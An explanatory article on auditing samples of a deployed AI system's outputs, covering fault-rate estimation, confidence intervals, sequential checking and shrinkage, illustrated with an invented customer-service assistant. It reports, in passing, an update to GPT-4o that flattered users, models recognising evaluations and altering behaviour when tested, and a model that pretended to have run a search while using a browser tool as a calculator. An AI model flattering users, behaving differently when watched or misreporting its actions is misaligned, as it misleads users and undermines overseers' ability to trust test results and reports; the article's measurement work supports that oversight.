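# Audit sampling for deployed AI systems: how many outputs to check, and which

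## What it means to audit a sample of an AI system's outputs

Audit sampling is a way of checking an AI system that is already in use. The system handles far more requests than people can read, so its operator (the company or public body that runs it) has reviewers check some of the outputs carefully and draws conclusions about the rest. Call centres did this long before they had AI. A supervisor may review a few dozen calls a day out of thousands, as Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, produce still more to read. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that even non-technical employees at the AI company Anthropic would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce.

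An *output* is what the system produced for one request, whether an answer, a decision, or an agent's whole run on a task. A *fault* is an output that a careful reviewer, applying a written standard, would judge unacceptable. An *audit* is a person's careful check of one output after the system has produced it. The *audit rate* is the share of outputs that people audit, and the *fault rate* is the share of outputs that are faults.

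The fault rate depends on the unit being counted. An agent's run can involve hundreds of steps, and if the unit is the run, one with three mistakes still counts as one fault. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), graders labelled only the last reply in each conversation. Labelling whole conversations would have given a different rate for the same traffic. The rate also depends on the written standard, because two careful reviewers can disagree about a case it doesn't cover, and then the rate has no definite value.

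A *request type* is a category of requests whose fault rate the operator tracks separately. Separate tracking is useful because an operator who knows only the overall rate may trust some categories far too much. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reports figures for an AI program that reads clinical notes and records facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, in 28 categories. Over 81 notes, the program agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. With 81 notes in each category, that spread is too wide to be chance.

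### Tests, approvals, monitors and outside auditors

Several other kinds of checking go on around AI systems, and people sometimes call them audits as well.

Testing before release mostly uses requests that the testers choose. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the company's pre-release tests at the time: sets of test questions, hands-on sessions with experts, safety evaluations (including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), and a trial with a small number of users. Only the trial involves requests as they arrive in real use, whereas an audit sample consists entirely of such requests.

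When an action requires approval, such as an assistant's proposal to close an account, it doesn't happen until a person agrees. This can prevent the harm altogether, but every such request has to wait for someone to review it. An audit doesn't delay outputs, so an output may already have had its effect by the time someone checks it.

In automated monitoring, a program, often another AI model, reads all traffic. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the purpose as spotting worrying behaviour and triggering automatic safeguards or a human review. The program's verdict doesn't establish that an output is faulty, because a fault is defined by a careful reviewer's verdict. If the monitor flags an output and a person checks it afterwards, that check is an audit.

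An outside audit of an AI company examines the company or its model, and need not sample customers' requests. The evaluation group METR (2026) assessed how far Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could do AI research and development before the model was released. METR had access to the model, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. A firm using the model could not learn from this assessment how often the model makes mistakes on refunds.

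### Why the sample has to come from real traffic

There are three reasons to doubt that tests before release predict fault rates well enough for an operator to do without most audits. The evidence for these reasons is uneven.

If an AI system's fault rate differs by request type, its overall fault rate will change whenever the mix of requests changes, even if the system itself stays the same. That mix can vary within a week. According to 新智元's *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's usage data, personal matters make up about 35% of conversations with its Claude models on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends. It also varies by season. On 14 April, the day before US tax returns are due, tax questions ran at eight times their daily average for May. Other changes are slower. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was seeing more people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than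 a year earlier.

Operators and suppliers do change deployed systems, though, and their tests can miss the resulting faults. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company's written standard for its models discouraged this behavior, so these answers were faults in the sense used here, but none of the release tests specifically checked for it. The test scores were good, and users in a small trial liked the new version, perhaps because it flattered them, but a thumbs-up doesn't check an answer against a standard. Two days after the full release, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI then withdrew the update.

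Anthropic had a similar experience in March and April 2026 with its programming assistant, Claude Code. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three separate changes, each of which degraded a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. One was a bug that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several layers of testing. The company's own use of the product and its tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and users' reports led to the fixes. But users can only report what they notice, and a customer who receives a wrong but plausible answer about a bill may never complain.

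Another difficulty is that models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best within that family.

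Models show that ability on request, but while working they also think about whether they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

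A model can often distinguish real traffic from tests. When Williams and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify its own past work, it labeled at least 98.9% of the runs from every traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named as a solution. In 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests of whether the model behaves as its makers intend, it explicitly reasoned that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

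It is much less clear how much this changes what models do. Anthropic's own investigators, reading the model's internal states, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from automated behaviour tests, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Discussing these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's size, or even its direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Operators therefore have no good way of knowing whether test results are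 right, though they also have no good reason to assume the results are wildly wrong. Auditing real outputs largely avoids this problem because the operator can draw the sample after the outputs exist, so a request that a reviewer will later read looks like any other when it arrives.

A compromise is to test on real requests. Williams and colleagues took past conversations, removed the last reply, and had a new model write a replacement. This gave useful forecasts, mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates that the same automated graders measured after release. But one fault, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, appeared 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations, against a forecast of 1.7. The researchers attributed most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system, rather than to changes in traffic. They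 estimated that without those differences their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They could detect the error only by measuring again on live traffic.

### An invented assistant

To compare methods, suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant that handles four types of request, totaling 1,000,000 a month.

| Request type | Requests a month | Fault rate | Faults a month | Loss per fault | Loss a month |
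|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 800,000 | 0.5% | 4,000 | $5 | $20,000 |
| Billing changes | 150,000 | 2% | 3,000 | $50 | $150,000 |
| Refund disputes | 45,000 | 4% | 1,800 | $200 | $360,000 |
| Irreversible account actions | 5,000 | 10% | 500 | $2,000 | $1,000,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.93% | 9,300 | | $1,530,000 |

General questions produce 43% of the faults but about 1% of the loss. Irreversible account actions, such as permanently closing an account, make up one request in 200 and cause nearly two thirds of the loss.

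Each audit takes ten minutes and costs $4. About five reviewers can audit 4,000 outputs a month for $16,000, an audit rate of 0.4%. Auditing every output would take about 1,250 reviewers and cost $4 million a month, more than two and a half times what all the faults cost the company.

The company does not have this table. It can count its requests by type and estimate fairly well from its accounts what a wrong refund costs. But it does not know the fault rates, so it cannot calculate the number of faults or the monthly losses. It has to learn these, mainly from audits.

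### What the audits are for

An operator may audit a system's outputs to measure the fault rate, to find faults, to correct them in time, or to influence whoever is responsible for them. A sample that serves one of these purposes well can be nearly useless for another.

Measuring the fault rate requires random audits, meaning audits of outputs drawn by chance with a known probability. Otherwise, the operator can't project the result to the outputs nobody read. If the company spreads its 4,000 audits at random over all traffic, it can expect to find about 37 faults, a rate close to the true 0.93%. But the sample will contain only about 20 irreversible account actions, with perhaps two faults among them, so this approach is a very poor way to find faults in those actions.

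Targeted audits, in which the operator picks outputs that seem likely to be faulty or harmful, are better for finding faults. If the company spends all 4,000 audits on irreversible account actions, it can expect to find about 400 faults, more than ten times as many as in a random sample of the same size. But it learns nothing about the other 995,000 requests, and if someone reports the 10% as the assistant's overall fault rate, the figure is more than ten times too high. More audits of the same kind do not correct this. Ao and colleagues prove that when reviewers check the cases that look doubtful, the plain average of their verdicts can stay wrong even with infinitely many audits. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which proposes a way to rank a model's answers by how likely they are to be wrong, therefore separates finding errors from measuring how common they are. Reviewers check the answers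 most likely to be wrong, and the auditor separately measures how much error remains among the answers released.

When an audit is meant to correct faults in time to prevent or limit harm, its timing matters too. A random sample that reviewers read at the end of the month can measure how well the system performed that month, but the review may come too late to help anyone affected. A wrong billing change does little damage if a reviewer catches it before the next bill goes out. If the system wrongly closes an account for good, hours may matter, because nobody can reopen it and an early call to the customer can at most limit the resulting loss. In that case, a quick audit of the right output is more useful than a thorough one the following week.

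An audit meant to influence the assistant works through the people and firms responsible for it: the team that writes its instructions, the supplier of the model, and the manager who decides what it may do without approval. They need to see faults in enough detail to trace the cause, and to expect that any part of the work may be audited. If the supplier knows that the company never checks answers to general questions, it has little reason to spend money on improving them. Audits with this aim should therefore cover every request type, including those where faults cost the company little, which a search for costly faults would skip.

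All of these draw on the same 4,000 audits, and the company cannot divide those audits sensibly without knowing the fault rates. The $2,000 loss alone suggests that account actions deserve attention. But an audit of an account action is ten times as likely to find a fault if one in ten goes wrong as if one in a hundred does, and the company can only learn the rate by auditing some.

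## How many audits it takes to measure or find a fault

The company does 4,000 audits a month. How many it needs depends on whether it wants to measure how often the assistant goes wrong or to catch a single example of a particular fault. Both goals require a very large number of audits when faults are rare.

### From a sample to a fault rate

In the simplest random sample, every output has the same chance of selection. Uneven chances are often better, but the results then need a correction. Suppose the company draws 4,000 of the month's 1,000,000 outputs with equal chances. The true fault rate is 0.93%, so each draw has a 0.93% chance of picking a faulty output.

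The *binomial model* describes the number of faults in such a series of draws. With n audits and a fault rate of p, the expected number of faults is n × p, here about 37. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically varies by chance, is the square root of n × p × (1 − p), here about 6. In about 95% of samples, the count is within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected number, or roughly 25 to 49.

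The measured fault rate is the number of faults divided by the number of audits. Its standard error is the square root of p × (1 − p) / n, where p is the true fault rate and n is the number of audits. The company doesn't know p, so it uses its sample's rate instead. If reviewers find 37 faults, the measured rate is about 0.93% and the standard error is 0.15 percentage points. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 0.30 points, so the company can report a fault rate of about 0.93%, plus or minus 0.30 points.

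That range, from about 0.6% to 1.2%, is a *95% confidence interval*. If the company drew many fresh samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. People often misread this as a 95% chance that the true rate lies in the one interval they have, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025).

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of audits, so halving it takes four times as many. A margin of 0.15 points would take 16,000 audits a month, at a cost of $64,000. Comparing two months is less precise than measuring one, because both measurements contain error. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for AI tests, gives the standard error of the difference as the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. With 4,000 audits in each month, the margin on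 the difference is at least 0.42 points. If the fault rate rose from 0.93% to 1.3%, customers would receive 3,700 more faulty outputs a month, and the audits could easily fail to detect the increase.

### Why "audit 5%" is not yet a plan

The formula for the margin contains the number of audits and the fault rate, but not the number of outputs. Strictly, the company should also multiply the margin by the square root of (1 − audit rate), because a sample that covers much of the traffic leaves less of it unknown. At an audit rate of 0.4%, this shrinks the margin by about 1/500 of its size. The table gives the margins for a true fault rate of 0.93%.

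| Outputs a month | Audits | Audit rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 4% | ±0.29 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 0.4% | ±0.30 points |
| 10,000,000 | 4,000 | 0.04% | ±0.30 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | ±0.82 points |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% | ±0.08 points |

Financial auditors work on the same basis. The Irish standard on audit sampling, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), lists the number of items in the population as having a "negligible effect" on sample size, with the caveat that sampling may not be efficient for small populations. The factors it lists that should change sample size include the error rate the auditor can tolerate, the error rate the auditor expects, and the assurance the auditor wants.

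A rule of thumb such as "audit 5%" doesn't determine how precise the estimate will be. At 10,000 requests a month, it gives a margin of error almost as large as the fault rate itself. Under the same rule, the company in the example would spend $200,000 a month to measure its overall fault rate far more precisely than most decisions require. It makes more sense to start with the margin the operator needs and calculate how many audits that takes.

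### When the sample contains few faults

The plus-or-minus formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Miller recommends the formula for AI tests in general. Bowyer and colleagues object that it makes intervals too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests of models whose true accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

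That failure is mild, but audits are a harder case because fault rates are close to zero. If a system's true fault rate is 1%, 100 audits have a 37% chance of finding no faults, and the formula then gives an interval from zero to zero. Over many such samples, the "95%" interval would contain the true rate only about 63% of the time. Even a few hundred audits may be too few for the formula if they find only two or three faults.

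Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that gives sensible results even for rates near zero. For 37 faults in 4,000 audits, the choice of interval barely matters, and the Wilson interval runs from 0.67% to 1.27%. The choice matters a great deal for the 20 or so irreversible account actions in such a sample. If two of them are faults, the Wilson interval runs from about 3% to 30%. The company would know that something is wrong with its riskiest request type, but not how serious the problem is.

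### Finding at least one fault

Sometimes the company only needs to know whether a certain kind of fault happens at all, because one example is enough to start an investigation. If a share p of outputs has the fault, one random audit misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent audits all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, that product has to be 5% or less. Taking logarithms gives

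n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − fault rate),

rounded up to a whole number. For a fault in 1 output in 100, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or −2.996 / −0.01005, which comes to 299 audits.

| Fault rate | Audits for a 90% chance | For 95% | For 99% | Cost at 95%, at $4 an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22 | 29 | 44 | $116 |
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 | $1,196 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | $11,980 |
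| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | $119,824 |

A fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many audits to find. With 4,000 random audits a month, the company will almost certainly catch a fault that affects 1 output in 1,000, but it has only a 33% chance of catching one that affects 1 in 10,000.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses the same calculation but proposes a different sort of audit. Auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who would have to explain it without help from AI. A failure would mean that nobody on the team understands some important part of the work, so the figures concern staff's understanding, not AI outputs.

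| Failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues assume that auditors choose at random and that failures are independent. They consider 17 audits per quarter a modest budget, which is true for a lab where 25% of the work would fail. But finding a failure falls far short of measuring how common failures are. One failure in 45 audits is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 12%.

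### What a clean sample proves

The detection formula also gives an upper limit on the fault rate when reviewers audit n outputs and find no faults. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which a sample of n outputs would have a 5% chance of containing no faults, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3 / n, which is called the *rule of three*. If reviewers audit 300 outputs and find no faults, the company can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. If they audit 4,000 and find none, the rate could still be as high as about 0.075%, or 750 faults a month.

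The rule is also used in drug safety to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in the trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this as a regulatory requirement, but warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. This happens when people treat the upper limit as an estimate. Thirty clean audits give an upper limit of 10%, which doesn't mean that one output in ten is faulty. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a service that estimates how many records in a collection match a description. The service uses a 90%-confidence version of the rule. If none of the n records in a sample match, it sets the upper limit at 2.303 / n or 1%, whichever is higher.

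Clean samples are also poor evidence that a repair has worked. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a small language model that its developers trained further to write a safe comparison of two secret codes. Two thousand runs typically turn up no failures either before or after the extra training, so they can't show whether the training helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to establish that it had.

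### Faults that share a cause

Faults often come in groups. One wrong sentence in the assistant's instructions can make every answer on a topic wrong, and a bad release can affect a whole day's outputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers varied the names and numbers in a school arithmetic problem about juggling balls, and about 82% of one model's failures came on versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

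If the company draws its 4,000 audits at random from the whole month's finished traffic, each draw has a 0.93% chance of hitting a fault however the faults are arranged, so the interval for that month is still valid. A problem arises when the sample itself is grouped. For example, if reviewers save time by drawing 400 customers and reading ten outputs for each, the tenth output adds less information than the first, because outputs for the same customer tend to resemble one another.

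Survey statisticians measure the loss by the *design effect*, which for groups of equal size is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of audits per group and ρ is the intraclass correlation. ρ is 0 if outputs in a group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if each group is either all sound or all faulty. With ten audits per customer and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 4,000 audits then give as much information as about 1,430 independent ones, and the margin grows from 0.30 to 0.50 points.

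Values of ρ are hard to guess. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on two reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one test, allowing for the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions. On the other, it made the standard error 10% larger. An operator that samples in groups therefore has to estimate the effect from its own audits.

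Sampling a single stretch of time is riskier. Suppose a bad release is live for one day of a 30-day month and causes 3,000 of the month's 9,300 faults. If the company audits only outputs from one day chosen at random, it will most likely pick a normal day and measure a fault rate of about 0.63%, plus or minus 0.24 points, which excludes the month's true rate of 0.93%. If it picks the bad day, it will measure nearly 10%. IAASA's standard warns against sampling such blocks because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other and differ from items elsewhere.

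Spreading the audits over the month solves that problem, but only for that month. A random sample from March includes no outputs from a release that goes out in April, and its confidence interval doesn't account for any changes that release makes.

Faults with a shared cause are easier to find once reviewers have seen the first. IAASA's standard suggests that when errors share a feature, such as a product line or time period, the auditor may check every item with that feature. With audits spread over the month, about 12 of the 37 faults would come from the day of the bad release, enough for someone to notice the date and look for the rest.

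### Looking at the results as they come in

Audit results come in a few hundred at a time, and a manager who can see a running total will check it long before the month ends. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable at its stated level only if it is checked once, on a sample whose size doesn't depend on the results. Each extra check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value by luck, and a manager who acts the first time this happens will act wrongly far more than 5% of the time.

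Medical trials have the same problem. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978), Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that in 33 of them, researchers had looked at the results while the trial was still running. He described how the chance of a false finding grows when there is no real effect and researchers repeatedly test the accumulating data at the 5% level.

| Looks at the growing data | Chance of at least one false finding |
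|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Suppose the true fault rate is exactly 1%, the limit in the company's contract with its supplier, and the manager checks every working day whether the interval excludes 1%. Over 20 working days, the chance of a false conclusion is about 25%. Pocock's remedy was to use a stricter test at each check. For ten checks, a significance level of about 1% at each keeps the total chance of a false conclusion near 5%. But this method requires setting the maximum number of checks in advance, which managers seldom do.

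Fresh samples have a related problem. If the company draws a new sample each month and computes a new 95% interval, the chance that at least one of the year's 12 intervals misses the true value is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) analyzes this problem for an AI system that renews a statistical guarantee every 100 queries. If each renewal has a 5% risk of failure, at least one failure becomes practically certain as the renewals add up. One remedy is to divide the 5% among a fixed number of checks. If the number isn't fixed, the company can give each successive check a smaller share, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

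A *confidence sequence* lets the manager audit a single growing sample without planning in advance when to check the results. It is a series of intervals, updated after every audit, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance at each sample size separately. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) says the two differ only in whether the words "for all sample sizes" are inside or outside the probability statement. The manager can look daily, stop when the answer is clear enough, or continue past the planned number, and the 95% still holds.

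One way to build such a sequence is with imaginary bets. For each candidate fault rate, an imaginary gambler starts with $1, can't go into debt, and bets on the audit results at odds that would be fair if the candidate were the true rate. If the candidate is 1%, for example, a bet on "fault" pays 99 to 1. If the candidate is the true rate, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, however long the game lasts. The statistician strikes out every candidate against which the gambler has reached $20. The remaining candidates form the interval, and the true rate has at least a 95% chance of never being struck out.

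The resulting interval is wider than the ordinary one, but less than twice as wide, according to Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. If that carries over to the assistant, the margin after 4,000 audits would be between 0.30 and 0.60 percentage points. The simplest formula in the paper allows for outcomes as variable as a fair coin toss. For the assistant, it would give a margin of about 3.3 points, which is too wide to be useful for a rate near 1%. Another version in the paper accounts for how little the results actually vary, so it suits rare faults much better.

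A test on real data also shows how many more labels it takes to be free to stop at any time. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, estimated an average of human judgments from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They needed about 870 human labels to narrow a confidence sequence to a total width of 10 points, while the best rival method needed about 1,100. A single look at a plain random sample would need at most 385 for the same width. The freedom to stop at any time therefore more than doubled the number of labels, even with AI models helping to choose which items people should label. An operator who will look only once, at the end of the month, should use the ordinary interval.

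A sample with no faults is an exception, because the rule of three holds however often anyone checks the results. After n clean audits, its ceiling of 3 / n is below the true fault rate p only if n is more than 3 / p, and the chance of a sample staying clean that long is at most 5%.

None of these methods makes old audits representative of new conditions. If the assistant's fault rate jumps in June, a running average that began in January will take months to fully reflect the increase.

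### Very rare, very harmful faults

Random sampling is impractical for measuring the rarest faults. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, takes about 10 million random samples. The company would have to audit every output for ten months, which would cost $40 million.

Finding one example of a fault takes fewer audits than measuring its rate, but still far more than the budget allows. Suppose ten of the assistant's million monthly outputs reveal one customer's details to another. The chance that 4,000 random audits include any of them is about 4%. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 300,000 audits. At 4,000 a month, that would take more than six years, during which about 750 disclosures would occur.

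Researchers who test models have reduced these numbers by making failures more common. Kim and colleagues let a program learn which versions of a problem cause errors, test those more often, and correct the estimate afterwards. This cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156. Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the effect of safety training until the model fails often, then work back to the original rate. With about 1,000 labelled runs they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates came within a factor of three of direct measurements. But both methods require researchers to be able to run the model as often as they like on inputs they choose, and the second also requires the model's internal probabilities before and after the training. Both measure failures on those chosen inputs, so they can't replace a sample of what customers ask.

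An operator can apply the same idea by looking where faults are more likely. This requires a cue, visible before the audit, that separates suspicious outputs from the rest. Bodkin and colleagues similarly think that early detection in their own audits depends on signs of risk when failure rates are low. Suppose a simple search for account details that don't belong to the customer flags 2,000 of the assistant's outputs a month, including eight of the ten disclosures. Reviewers can read all 2,000 for $8,000, half the monthly budget, and find all eight. Auditing 2,000 random outputs a month would find one disclosure about every four years. The search still misses two disclosures a month, and the company can't afford enough random audits to find that out.

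## Fault rates by type of request

An operator can look where faults are more likely only if it knows how the fault rate varies across its traffic. The assistant's overall fault rate is 0.93%, but the rate ranges from 0.5% for general questions to 10% for irreversible account actions.

### Choosing the types

A company can sort requests by task, customer group, the tool the assistant used, the amount at stake, or clusters of similar requests that a program finds in the traffic. The same output can belong to different types depending on how the company sorts. Suppose a customer asks how closing an account works, and the assistant closes the account, causing a $2,000 loss. If the company sorts by what the customer asked, this is a general question, a type whose faults usually cost $5. Sorting by the tool used makes it an irreversible account action and groups it with losses of similar size.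 The company should therefore sort expensive actions by what the assistant did. However, an update that makes the assistant use a tool more often will then change both the size of that type and its fault rate.

Grouping requests into clusters by meaning adds the assumption that all requests in a cluster are equivalent, as *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) notes, but requests that read alike can fail for different reasons. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped 1,253 hard test tasks in several ways. Grouping by meaning alone left 45% of the tasks in no group, while grouping mainly by which of 18 AI models failed each task left out only 3%. An operator with one model can't use the second method, but it can check that its clusters differ in fault rate before relying on them.

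However the company sorts requests, it must be able to assign each one to a type before it knows whether the output was faulty. It couldn't use a type such as "requests that led to a complaint" to pick out new outputs for checking, and that type's fault rate would be high almost by definition. The assignment also has to be accurate, especially for small types. If a program wrongly files 1% of general questions under account actions, it adds 8,000 mostly sound outputs to 5,000 risky ones, and the measured fault rate for account actions falls from 10% to about 4%.

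Cluster definitions need to stay the same long enough to show a trend, because nobody can compare March with April if the program redraws its clusters every month. The company can freeze the definitions and store enough detail with each audit to re-sort old results when a change becomes unavoidable. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores such detail at the image-sharing site Pinterest, where it measures the daily share of views that go to content that breaks the site's rules. Pinterest draws one random sample a day and records details such as the viewer's country and the age of the content, so analysts can break down the results in new ways without drawing another sample.

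Splitting a type of request is worthwhile only if the parts differ in fault rate or in loss per fault. With the same total number of audits, splitting a type into four equal parts doubles the margin of error for each part. If answers about opening hours and answers about delivery are both wrong 0.5% of the time, and each fault costs $5, the company gains nothing by tracking them separately.

### Estimating the rate of a small type

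Of 4,000 random audits, only about 20 fall on account actions. If two of those show faults, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the fault rate runs from about 1% to 32%. This interval uses exact binomial probabilities and is a little more cautious than the Wilson interval. With so few audits, an analyst will want to borrow information from the rest of the traffic.

Statisticians do this by *shrinkage*, which moves a noisy estimate for one group toward a value that other information suggests. A simple version uses a *beta prior*, a curve that describes which fault rates seemed plausible before the audits. It works like a set of imaginary audits added to the real ones:

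estimate = (imaginary faults + faults found) / (imaginary audits + audits done).

Suppose the analyst sees an overall fault rate of about 1% and chooses a prior equivalent to one fault in 100 imaginary audits. The estimate for account actions becomes (1 + 2) / (100 + 20), or 2.5%, when the true rate is 10%. The same calculation gives a 95% range of about 0.5% to 6%, which excludes the true rate. The raw audits left the rate very uncertain, but adding the prior makes the estimate precise and wrong, and it understates the type's $1 million monthly loss by $750,000.

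The overall rate was a poor choice because it mostly reflects general questions, and the weight of 100 audits was arbitrary. A better prior accounts for how much the types differ. The four true rates average about 4% and vary widely, so a beta prior fitted to them has the weight of only about 22 audits and would give an estimate of about 7% for account actions. In practice the company doesn't know the true rates, and four types are too few to show how widely rates vary, so shrinkage is better suited to an operator with dozens of types.

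Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested it on that scale. Their method gives each group's own result a weight of

σ² / (σ² + d),

where σ² measures how much the true rates vary around the values that the method would predict for them, and d is the sampling variance of the group's own result. A group with few labels has a large d, so its own result counts for little. Kawano and colleagues estimated one language model's accuracy on 34 kinds of test question, with about 27 labels for each kind. The typical error fell from 8.2 percentage points without shrinkage to 5.9 with the best version.

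Shrinking every group's estimate toward a common average barely helped, though. Most of the gain came from extra information about each group, such as how often earlier models had answered its questions correctly. For the assistant, this suggests moving the estimate for account actions toward last year's rate for account actions rather than toward the rate for all traffic. Kawano and colleagues also used 68,371 chatbot answers that users had rated from 1 to 100, divided into 63 groups. In the groups with the fewest ratings, their chosen method cut the average width of the intervals from 15 points to 7.

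More audits solve the problem more directly. Auditing 400 account actions costs $1,600 and would put the rate at about 10%, plus or minus 3 points. Even the badly chosen prior would then have a limited effect, because 40 faults in 400 audits would give an estimate of 8.2% rather than 10%.

### When the worst-looking type is worst by chance

An operator that tracks many types will tend to look first at the one with the highest measured fault rate. Suppose the company spends a month's 4,000 audits on general questions, divided into 40 topics with 100 audits each, and every topic has the same true fault rate of 0.5%. On average, three or four topics will show two or more faults, a measured rate of at least 2%, or four times the true rate. There is a 43% chance that at least one topic will show three or more. A manager who acts on that topic will be responding to chance, because its true fault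 rate is no higher than the others'.

One remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% risk of a false finding among the 40 topics, just as a manager can divide it among repeated checks. A topic then needs five faults in its 100 audits to count as worse than normal. But a topic with a true fault rate of 3%, six times the normal rate, would reach five faults only about 18% of the time.

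The company would do better to treat the first result as a suspicion and audit 300 fresh outputs from that topic, which costs $1,200. The chance of finding five or more faults among them is about 2% if the true rate is 0.5%, and about 95% if it is 3%. The company shouldn't count the original 100 audits in this second test, because it chose the topic after seeing their unusually bad results.

Shrinkage also makes the ranking somewhat more reliable, since it moves extreme results from small groups toward the middle. Medical researchers have the same problem when they look for patients whom a treatment doesn't help. In simulated trials with one such subgroup, reported in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), ordinary estimates ranked that subgroup worst only 51% of the time. Shrinkage raised this to between 63% and 67%,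 though stronger shrinkage made the estimates more biased.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure called JANUS for deciding which apparent patterns to report. The auditor first fixes a list of yes/no properties, such as whether a request is long, and divides the checked examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. On the discovery set, JANUS compares error rates between examples with and without each property. It then creates decoys by randomly shuffling the yes/no labels of real properties among the examples, keeping the number of yeses the same. Decoys have no real connection with the errors, so they show how large a difference chance can produce.

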